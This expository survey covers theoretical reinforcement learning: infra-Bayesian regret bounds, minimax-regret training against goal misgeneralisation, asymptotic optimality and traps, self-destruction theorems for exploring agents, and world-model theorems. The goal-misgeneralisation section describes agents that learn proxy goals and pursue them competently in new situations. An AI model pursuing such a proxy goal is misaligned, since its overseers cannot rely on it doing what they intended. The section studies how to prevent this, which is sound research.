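The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. It does better only when the prior is badly wrong, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times higher. One pull of the trapped arm lowers expected reward by about 9.6, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world lowers it by 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which would therefore avoid the better-paying one if it put the risk above about 4 per cent, so its prior would probably have to understate the risk severely for the infra-Bayesian agent to do better.

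The same program handles Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. A predictor puts $10 into a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the program switched to that choice at that threshold. The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule, not learning.

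### Regret against a guarantee

For an agent that has to learn which hypothesis is true, the theory defines regret by comparison with the best guarantee. If V* is the highest guaranteed reward per round under the true hypothesis, the regret over T rounds is

R = T × V* − expected total reward

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) introduced this definition for bandits and showed that the problem can be viewed as a zero-sum game between the agent and its environment, in which the agent does not know which moves the environment is allowed to make.

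This removes the difficulty with hopeless environments. A hypothesis that allows every outcome does not guarantee any reward, so no agent can have positive regret against it. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the strongest guarantee among them. If arm 1 always pays with a probability of at least 0.6, the agent must average close to 0.6 in the long run, which a fixed preference for arm 2 does not ensure.

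Kosoy's regret bound for a version of linear bandits grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The forum post *linear infra bayesian bandits* calls this the first nontrivial regret bound for infra-Bayesian agents, and says an efficient algorithm was missing probably because nobody had got around to finding one. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound so that it grows with the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. They also reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T for tasks divided into episodes, where the environment can choose the next state's distribution from a set, again without an efficient algorithm.

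Their learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor's wealth can exceed that total, so the errors that bettors profit from must add up to a small amount.

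Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient algorithm with √T regret. In their setting, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy for each arm. An adversary may choose any outcomes that satisfy the equations. The algorithm keeps an estimate of which outcomes are possible and plays the arm that looks best in the worst case. It stays with that arm until the average outcome strays too far from the estimate, then widens the estimate and chooses again. The number of these corrections grows only with the logarithm of T. The algorithm does not need to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but does not.

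An earlier version of the algorithm, which played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, had regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from the authors' notes. No algorithm can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then cannot efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. In another example, finding the best arm is easy for an agent that knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

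None of these results solves the problem of traps, because they all apply to settings where the agent can try again. A bandit agent chooses again each round, and each episode of an episodic task starts afresh. Suppose instead that the agent must make a final choice between two doors, one worth 1 and the other 0. An agent that knows which door is better can get 1, but one that doesn't has a worst-case regret of at least one half.

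### Training on the mazes with the highest regret

Minimax regret can also serve as a training method. An agent trained to score well on average may learn a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in almost all training environments but not elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the agent then competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. For example, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may instead learn to go to that corner.

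*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training for average performance permits goal misgeneralization. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but 0.1 per cent of the training mazes, and training can end with any policy whose average score is within 0.01 of the best. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training can end with it. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, that policy may fail nearly every time.

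A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum cannot fail in this way. In their main theorem, the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 in each maze, and so at most 0.01 under any mixture of mazes. If the agent can't see everything relevant, the bound on this loss rises by the minimum worst-case regret, which is one half in the two-door example with a final choice.

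The experiments used three tasks in randomly generated mazes:

- The mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the corner.
- The mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish.
- The mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training on random mazes with two methods that select mazes for high regret. The simpler method stores mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also randomly edits stored mazes. Both methods require the best possible score in each maze, and the researchers either calculated it exactly or estimated it as the highest score the agent had reached there so far. They varied the share of training mazes that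 distinguish the true goal from the proxy from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100 per cent.

In the corner and key tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing ones. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. The editing method with exact scores was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

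With estimated scores, the editing method did worse than standard training in the key task. An agent rarely scores high by chance in a maze with only three chests, so its best score so far is far below the maximum. The method then underestimates the regret and undersamples the mazes that would correct the goal. The methods also have to encounter a distinguishing maze before they can repeat it. When the training mazes included none, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

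Training for the best worst-case value would not be a safe substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can still produce the wrong goal if some mazes have a low maximum score. Every policy gets the same low value in a maze whose cheese is walled off, so that maze can determine the worst case even though the mouse can learn nothing from it. Every policy also has zero regret there, so a method that selects mazes with high regret would not select it.

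The theorem assumes that the designers can generate the relevant mazes and that the reward is correct in all of them. The second assumption is harder to meet outside a simulation, because designers are most likely to overlook reward errors in rare situations. A method that searches for high regret would find those situations and train the agent on the faulty reward.

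## Long-run optimality, exploration and traps

An agent that starts out ignorant must make some mistakes, but *asymptotic optimality* requires these to die out over time in every environment of a class. It needs no weights on the environments, and it excludes many policies even when the class contains all computable environments. However, an agent that has fallen into a trap also counts as optimal, because it can no longer do any better.

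### The strong and the weak form

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare two values at every step. One is the best value that any policy could achieve from that point on, V*(h), where h is the history so far. The other is the value of the agent's own policy from that point on, V(h). The difference is the agent's shortfall:

shortfall = V*(h) − V(h)

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of its shortfalls over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment. If chance is involved, this convergence must happen with probability 1. Discounting restarts at each step, so with γ = 0.95 the coming step always has 5 per cent of the weight. Without the restart, all values would shrink towards zero over time, and every policy would qualify.

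Both values start from the history that the agent has already produced, so the agent is not penalized for reward it lost earlier or for missing a better position that it could have reached with other actions.

When the agent can choose between two doors again at every step, "always left" has a permanent shortfall of 1 in right-pays, so it fails both forms. "Try and keep" has no shortfall after the first step in either left-pays or right-pays. Suppose an agent knows the better door but opens the other one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its shortfall is at least 0.05 at each of these steps, which never end, so it fails the strong form. But it makes only 20 such mistakes in the first million steps, so its average shortfall over them is about 0.00002, and it meets the weak form.

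Both forms also exclude the table that copies AIXI for k steps and then repeats one action forever, although this table scores almost as well as AIXI on the universal intelligence measure. If the repeated action never gives reward and another action always does, the table's shortfall stays at 1 after step k, however large k is.

The drawback of asymptotic optimality is that an agent's behaviour over any finite period doesn't matter. An agent could act at random for a trillion steps, then start to learn, and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike nevertheless regards it as the only one of his candidate definitions that is achievable, excludes some policies and does not depend on a prior.

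### Why no deterministic agent meets the strong form

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, whichever computable discount function is used.

The proof uses two doors: opening the left door always gives a reward of 0.5, and opening the right door gives none. With γ = 0.95, the next six steps carry about 26 per cent of the discount weight, so an agent that is about to open the right door six times in a row has a shortfall of at least 0.13. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never opens the right door six times in a row again.

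A second environment is identical up to step T. After that, opening the right door six times in a row unlocks it, and the sixth opening and all later ones give a reward of 1. The agent never does this, so it receives the same rewards as in the first environment and behaves the same way. Its value is at most 0.5, while opening the right door from the current step on has a value of about 0.77, so the shortfall never drops below 0.27.

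The agent's shortfall can vanish only if it stops exploring, but once it stops, the environment can change without the agent noticing.

No deterministic computable policy meets the weak form, because one can build a computable environment that always rewards the action the policy does not take. If the agent is far-sighted enough, no deterministic policy meets it, computable or not. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. An agent that is 1,000 steps old would have to explore for about another 1,000 steps to rule out a locked reward, and such long explorations keep pulling down its average.

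### Following the first model that fits

An agent can achieve the weak form with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent uses an ordered list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, it acts optimally for the first environment on the list that is consistent with its history. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions lasting about log t steps.

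The agent only moves forward through the list, because an environment that its history has contradicted stays contradicted. It never moves past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model, which may still be wrong about things the agent has not seen.

The bursts ensure that such errors do little harm. Suppose the optimal policy for the settled model kept falling well short of the best achievable value. During a burst, the agent might happen to take exactly the actions that are best in the true environment, and the result would contradict the model. If the agent chooses between two doors by coin flip, it has a 1 in 64 chance of taking a particular sequence of six actions. Because there are infinitely many bursts, such a burst eventually occurs, so the agent could not have settled on that model.

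"Sooner or later" can be a very long time, since the agent starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps. The agent is uncomputable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the agent for narrower classes of environments that a program can list.

### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*. The result holds for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight, not only for unusual priors such as the dogmatic one.

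Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with γ = 0.9 that can be described as a choice between two doors. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the right door always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting steps.

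At the start, exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries the right door once and returns to the left one if it gets nothing, its expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

Staying with the left door is worth 0.5. But suppose the agent tries the right door at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this door will never pay rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

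The agent therefore never opens the right door again. If that door starts giving a reward of 1 per step at step 101, the agent still gets only 0.5 per step forever.

Orseau's proof shows that something like this happens to every Bayesian agent of this kind. The proof uses an environment where one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another starts an expedition that gives no reward for a long time. The later an expedition starts, the longer it lasts, so that it takes up almost all of the discount weight. If AIXI started infinitely many expeditions, its value at those moments, and its own estimate of that value, would approach zero. But AIXI's weight on the true environment never falls below its initial value w, because the history never contradicts that environment. Since a reward of 0.5 is always available there, AIXI's estimate can never fall below w/2, so it must stop exploring after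 some step. In an environment that later puts a permanent reward of 1 at the end of the expedition, its shortfall then stays at 0.5, so its average shortfall does not go to zero either.

Orseau called this the "good enough" effect. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a natural feature of AIXI, which explores only where it expects the information to be useful. Meulemans and colleagues attribute AIXI's failure to a bad choice of prior, but Orseau's theorem implies that no prior over the full class avoids it.

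### Adding exploration to a Bayesian agent

Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally acts like AIXI. At intervals, it calculates how much it expects its beliefs to change if it spends the next stretch of time on the most informative actions. If the expected change is above a threshold, it explores for the whole stretch. The threshold falls over time, but exploration still becomes rarer because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, provided that the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age.

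*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines, explores without calculating the value of information. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment until most of the discount weight has passed, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment.

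Leike explains why by considering what the drawn environment could be like:

- If it resembles the true environment, the agent acts almost optimally.
- If it promises more reward than the true environment offers, the agent is disappointed and gives it less weight.
- If it promises less, the agent may learn nothing from following it. But when the agent draws a better environment, it gets more reward than the pessimistic one predicted, and the pessimistic one loses weight.

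Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each environment it samples. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where it repeatedly sets out to look for a reward that is not there. Each time, it continues after the first wasted step even though turning back would be better. With γ = 0.95, this leaves a shortfall of at least 0.024 infinitely often. Bad samples become rarer, so the expected shortfall still goes to zero.

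This exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward by AIXI's standard. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, and exactly one of a thousand others always pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that considers each of the thousand equally likely to be the best machine stays with the first one. Over a thousand steps, it earns 10 less than it would have by always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and earns about 500 less.

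Whether any agent could meet the strong form was unknown until 2019, when Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent called Inq does so in every computable environment. The result holds if the agent's horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. It is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem because Inq acts partly at random. A deterministic agent loses a fixed amount whenever it explores, but a random one can explore with a probability that shrinks towards zero, so its expected loss at each step shrinks too. It still explores infinitely often if the probability falls slowly enough, for example as 1/t at step t.

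Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next action. It decides again at every step, which avoids the lasting commitment that causes problems for Thompson sampling. But the probability of following a ten-step expedition is at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the probability of making that choice ten times in a row is below 10^−30. As with Lattimore and Hutter's agent, the guarantee gives no useful time limit.

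### An agent without a model of its environment

All these agents maintain explicit hypotheses about their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, which instead predicts its own future discounted reward for each action directly from the history. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any margin ε chosen in advance. Deterministic agents cannot achieve this for margins below 1/4. The shortfall need not go to zero, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. For a margin of 0.1 with γ = 0.95, the theorem allows one random decision in 2,000 steps. If the agent opened the right door only when acting randomly, its chance of opening it six steps in a row would be about 1 in 4 × 10^21.

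The proof assumes that AIQI's set of hypotheses contains the true probabilities of its future rewards. This condition is demanding because these rewards depend on the agent's own later choices, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee point to one way to meet it, an idealised construction called a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about agents that consult it.

AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. When learning from histories that another policy produced, AIXI becomes optimal if any policy can, but AIQI may not, because it learns the value of actions under the other policy's behaviour instead of its own.

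### An agent in a trap has no shortfall

When the choice between two doors is final, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class that contains the left-pays and right-pays environments. The table shows the "always left" policy in the right-pays environment from the second step on.

| | Final choice | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best value still achievable | 0 | 1 |
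| Value of "always left" | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 1 |

Although the agent receives nothing in both cases, the definition excludes it only if the right door is still available. Behind the wrong door, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. Regret does count the lost reward, but no policy can keep it low in both environments.

Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this problem in their original paper and said it seems unavoidable when learning in environments where the agent can't always return. Leike and Hutter add that an agent could meet the weak form by deliberately entering a trap where acting optimally is easy, which is a degenerate solution to the problem of learning.

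A larger class of environments makes this problem worse. For every trap, the class of all computable environments contains another environment in which the same actions lead to a great reward. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart until it tries those actions, so it has to try them.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. It concerns any event the agent could bring about, and their main example is the agent's own destruction. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if four things exist:

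- a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring
- a computable plan for what to do in it
- a fixed number of steps for which the agent has to follow the plan
- a fixed probability above zero that doing so causes the event, each time the situation occurs

The theorem is that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself.

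The proof also requires a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. If it did, no untried plan could offer more, and the agent could safely stop exploring.

Suppose an agent follows some plan only ten times, although it keeps getting the chance to follow it. The class contains an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent has followed the plan an eleventh time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never sees a difference, so it behaves the same way in both environments and keeps missing a much higher value in the second. It is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal. An agent that is must follow every such plan infinitely often, including plans that risk its destruction. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.00004.

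A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive share of all steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven assumption. AIQI does too, because it constantly takes random actions, which give every finite plan a fixed chance of being carried out whenever the situation occurs.

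The theorem does not define destruction, so it applies to any definition, such as a reward of 0 forever. The word "incapacitated" is more open to dispute, because destruction also becomes inaccessible if the risk from every plan shrinks towards zero. This could happen because the agent has made itself very secure, and few people would call such an agent incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues concede that an event can become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to true incapacitation. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent that explores rarely might do useful work for a very long time before it comes to harm.

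### Preferring Bayesian optimality

One reply is that the theorem discredits asymptotic optimality rather than learning agents in general. The requirement covers worlds where jumping off a cliff has always been fatal but will bring endless reward tomorrow, and a sensible agent would not jump to find out. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though he knew he might be missing something wonderful.

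A Bayesian agent such as AIXI can make the same decision, because it weighs the possible gain from an experiment against the possible harm. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau argued that this behaviour is "still the most rational one", even though it can be suboptimal. Cohen and colleagues also consider it reasonable, given their result.

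This is a good reason not to demand asymptotic optimality where mistakes can be fatal. But dropping that demand makes optimality depend on the prior again, and with a dogmatic prior almost any behaviour can be optimal. Bayesian optimality alone therefore does not guarantee that the agent learns enough or avoids traps. The designer has to supply knowledge of what is dangerous, either through the prior or through a mentor who explores on the agent's behalf.

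### Environments where mistakes can be made good

The other solution is to exclude environments with traps from the class. Leike and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if past mistakes matter less and less to what the agent can still achieve. Their definition compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has followed the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from step t onwards goes to zero as t grows.

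In such environments, a policy whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has regret that grows more slowly than time, under mild conditions on the discounting. Its average loss per step, measured against the best policy from the start, therefore goes to zero, so an agent can no longer eliminate its shortfall by ruining its prospects. The theorem applies to Thompson sampling.

The recoverability assumption excludes the final choice between two doors, as intended. With geometric discounting, it also excludes many environments without any permanent trap. Suppose that after every wrong turn, the agent goes ten steps without reward before it can again earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.95, the agent's value after a wrong turn is about 0.60 instead of 1. This gap does not shrink over time, so the environment is not recoverable. Slot machines are still recoverable, because an agent can switch to a better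 one at once.

If the horizon grows with time, the class includes the ten-step detour again. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting step t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow roughly in proportion to √t. The next ten steps then carry about 5 per cent of the remaining weight after 10,000 steps and 0.5 per cent after a million.

Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning makes a related assumption, *ergodicity*, that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the class contains only ergodic environments with finitely many states and the horizon grows, even a Bayesian agent without added exploration is strongly asymptotically optimal. With a bounded horizon, a bad prior can still lock it into poor behaviour.

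Cohen and colleagues object that assuming ergodicity, here meaning that every mistake is reversible, excludes the danger that makes exploration difficult. They contrast this with the common assumption that random noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different shape, but an algorithm that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically in an environment where a mistake can't be undone.

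## What success across many environments implies about an agent's internals

The criteria discussed so far judge an agent only by what it does. Two agents that choose the same action after every history get the same score, even if one plans ahead and the other looks up its actions in a table. Some researchers have asked whether success in enough environments, or at enough goals, requires an agent to contain a *world model*, meaning information that can be used to predict how the environment will respond to each action. The answer depends on what counts as a model and on what the agent has to succeed at.

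### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. In their proof, the regulator detects the exact state of a system and responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

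If a regulator varied its response to the same state of the system, and the responses led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. A good regulator's responses to the same state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Varying the response then serves no purpose, so the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to a given state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

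This is a very weak notion of a model. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is a good regulator and responds the same way wherever the hole is. The fixed angle therefore counts as a model of the hole's location, although it contains no information about where the hole is. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator that merely copies the state it sees would also count as a model.

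Control theorists later proved a stricter result, the internal model principle, in which the controller's states must correspond one-to-one with those of the environment, and the controller must run without outside input whenever regulation is perfect. This rules out a constant putter angle if the hole can move. But Thobani describes a bicycle suspension spring that meets both conditions. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground, and its length stays constant when the ground is level, which is when regulation counts as perfect. The spring therefore qualifies as an internal model of the terrain, even though it doesn't predict anything about the road ahead.

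### One summary for many games

Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a delay and a variety of tasks. The regulator first receives data about the system and stores a summary of that data. It learns which of many games it has to play only after storing the summary, and it must choose its action using only the summary and this new information.

Suppose an agent reads a weather report in the morning, and in the afternoon someone offers it a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the agent only has to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds can be anything, it has to remember the probability itself, because for any two probabilities of rain, some bet is worth taking at one but not at the other.

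Wentworth's condition generalises this. For any two different beliefs that the data could justify, at least one game must have a different best action under each belief. The agent must also play every game optimally while storing as little information as possible in its summary of the data. Wentworth proved that the summary is then equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each state of the system given the data.

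The variety of games rules out summaries that omit something relevant, but only the limit on storage stops the agent from keeping the whole weather report and looking up the right action for each combination of report and bet. The theorem also requires perfect play. The stored belief is about the system's current state, so it need not include how the system would respond to each action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues for studying what an agent must retain from its history, as well as how its policy depends on the task.

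### Doorstops and detectives

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that needs neither optimal play nor a limit on storage, and that also covers agents that see only part of their environment. The agent's task is to keep the combined state of itself and its environment within a "good set", such as all the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting states from which the combined state never leaves this set.

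To find a model in such an agent, an observer picks a set of combined states that lies within the good set and that the system never leaves. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state. As the agent acts and receives sensor data, these beliefs change consistently with how the environment works, and they always imply that the task is going well. Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it this way.

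They accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, and that belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects passes through many internal states, and the beliefs attributed to the detective change with the evidence. The theorem applies to both because it requires success at only one task in one environment, which a doorstop can achieve. The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices as well as on the agent.

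### The agent structure problem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) asks when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure. Altair's working definition of that structure consists of a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select the best result.

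Success in a narrow class of environments does not imply such a structure. If the class contains only mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall always reaches the end. A more varied class would defeat this rule. Lookup tables are harder to exclude, because for any successful policy there could be a table that behaves the same way. Altair suggests two ways to filter them out.

The first is an upper limit on the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it quickly becomes enormous. A much shorter program that behaves equally well has to exploit some regularity. If the limit is too low, no successful policy remains, so Altair sets it high enough to admit at least one true agent.

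The second filter is a larger class of environments. A finite table may have no rows for the new situations, while a policy with a world model may generalise to them. Whether this filter works depends on the performance measure, because under discounting a larger class does not rule out the table that copies AIXI's first actions.

Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance. This is not yet a conjecture, because "amount of agent structure" and most of the other terms have no precise definition. Altair would be equally excited by a disproof, meaning a policy that performs well across environments and has no agent structure.

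### Two loops in a finite automaton

The forum post *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* uses the second filter to prove a small result of this type. It considers a series of finite environments, each containing all the states and goals of the previous one plus new ones. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of a goal and a starting state. The post compares policies by how fast this sum grows along the series.

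A table lists actions for a finite number of inputs and gives one default action for all others. Each input contains the goal, the starting state and everything that has happened since, so the table covers only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state. In all other combinations, it behaves exactly like a policy that always takes the default action. Its total performance can therefore exceed that policy's by at most a fixed amount.

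For example, suppose a table succeeds in all 1,000 combinations it covers, and its default action fails in all others. It succeeds in 1,000 combinations however large the environment becomes. A policy that succeeds in only 1 per cent of all combinations does better once there are more than 100,000.

If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every constant policy, then the policy cannot be a table. To learn something about its structure, the post assumes that the policy runs on a *finite automaton*. This is a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves to a new state after each symbol. Every state has an action assigned to it, and the machine takes the action of the state in which it finishes reading. The proof then has three steps:

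1. At least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. If only one action were, it could serve as the default, and a finite table could list the remaining inputs.
2. For each of these two actions, some inputs have more symbols than the automaton has states. While reading such an input, the automaton must return to a state it has already visited, so it contains a loop.
3. The two loops lead to different actions, so the post counts them as distinct.

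But the two loops can lie on the same circuit. For example, an automaton that alternates between two states can take one action after an even number of symbols and another after an odd number. It has the required structure, even though its actions depend only on the length of its input.

The theorem rules out tables, but the policies it allows may still be far from agents. The post's author describes the result as a starting point and says that the loops point only "vaguely in the direction of agent structure". The loops let the policy respond to infinitely many inputs according to some pattern, but the pattern need not involve predictions, plans or values. The theorem also implies nothing in environments where a constant policy does so well that no other policy can outgrow it.

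### Success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain at least the information of a world model, whatever its design or training. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations.

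The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

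Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that a procedure that sees only the agent's choices can estimate every such p with

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the error at depth 501 is at most 0.1.

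The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If p is 0.001 and δ is again 0.1, the limit at depth 501 is about 0.002, twice the event's probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The procedure works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each attempt. The agent may pursue either of two goals:

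- start by turning left, then press the button five times and have the door open at most k times
- start by turning right, then press the button five times and have the door open more than k times

The agent can always get back to the button, so its chance of success depends only on the door. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Choice of an optimal agent |
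|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | More than 3 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | At most 4 |

The agent changes its choice between k = 3 and k = 4. The procedure divides the midpoint, 3.5, by the five attempts to get an estimate of 0.7. This is exactly right only by luck, because with five attempts the possible estimates are 0.2 apart. An imperfect agent may also switch too early or too late. At k = 3 the two chances are so close that an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may already choose "at most 3", which would lower the estimate to 0.5.

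More attempts make the estimate more precise. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the first action adds one more, so 25 attempts give a goal of depth 51. To estimate one probability from m attempts, the proof uses only about m of these paired goals, so the agent does not have to succeed at every goal of that depth.

### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

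Richens and colleagues also considered *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals for the next step. Suppose two buttons open the door with the same probability. For an agent that wants the door open in the next step, pressing either button is optimal, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

The same argument works for any set of one-step goals. An observer of an optimal myopic agent learns only that no other action would have been better than the one it chose. This is always compatible with a world in which all actions have the same effects, where any single transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer therefore cannot narrow down any of these probabilities, even by watching the agent pursue every possible one-step goal. A wide range of goals helps the observer only if some of them require several steps.

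### New goals and changed environments

This theorem covers different goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt had already shown in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what affects what.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a room has a lamp and a light sensor that always switch on and off together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp controls the sensor or the sensor controls the lamp, and they are all an agent needs to plan for any goal in this room. But if someone covers the sensor, only an agent that knows which one controls the other can predict whether the lamp will go out. An agent that succeeds at every goal in one environment may therefore fail when the environment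 changes.

### Random choices and hidden states

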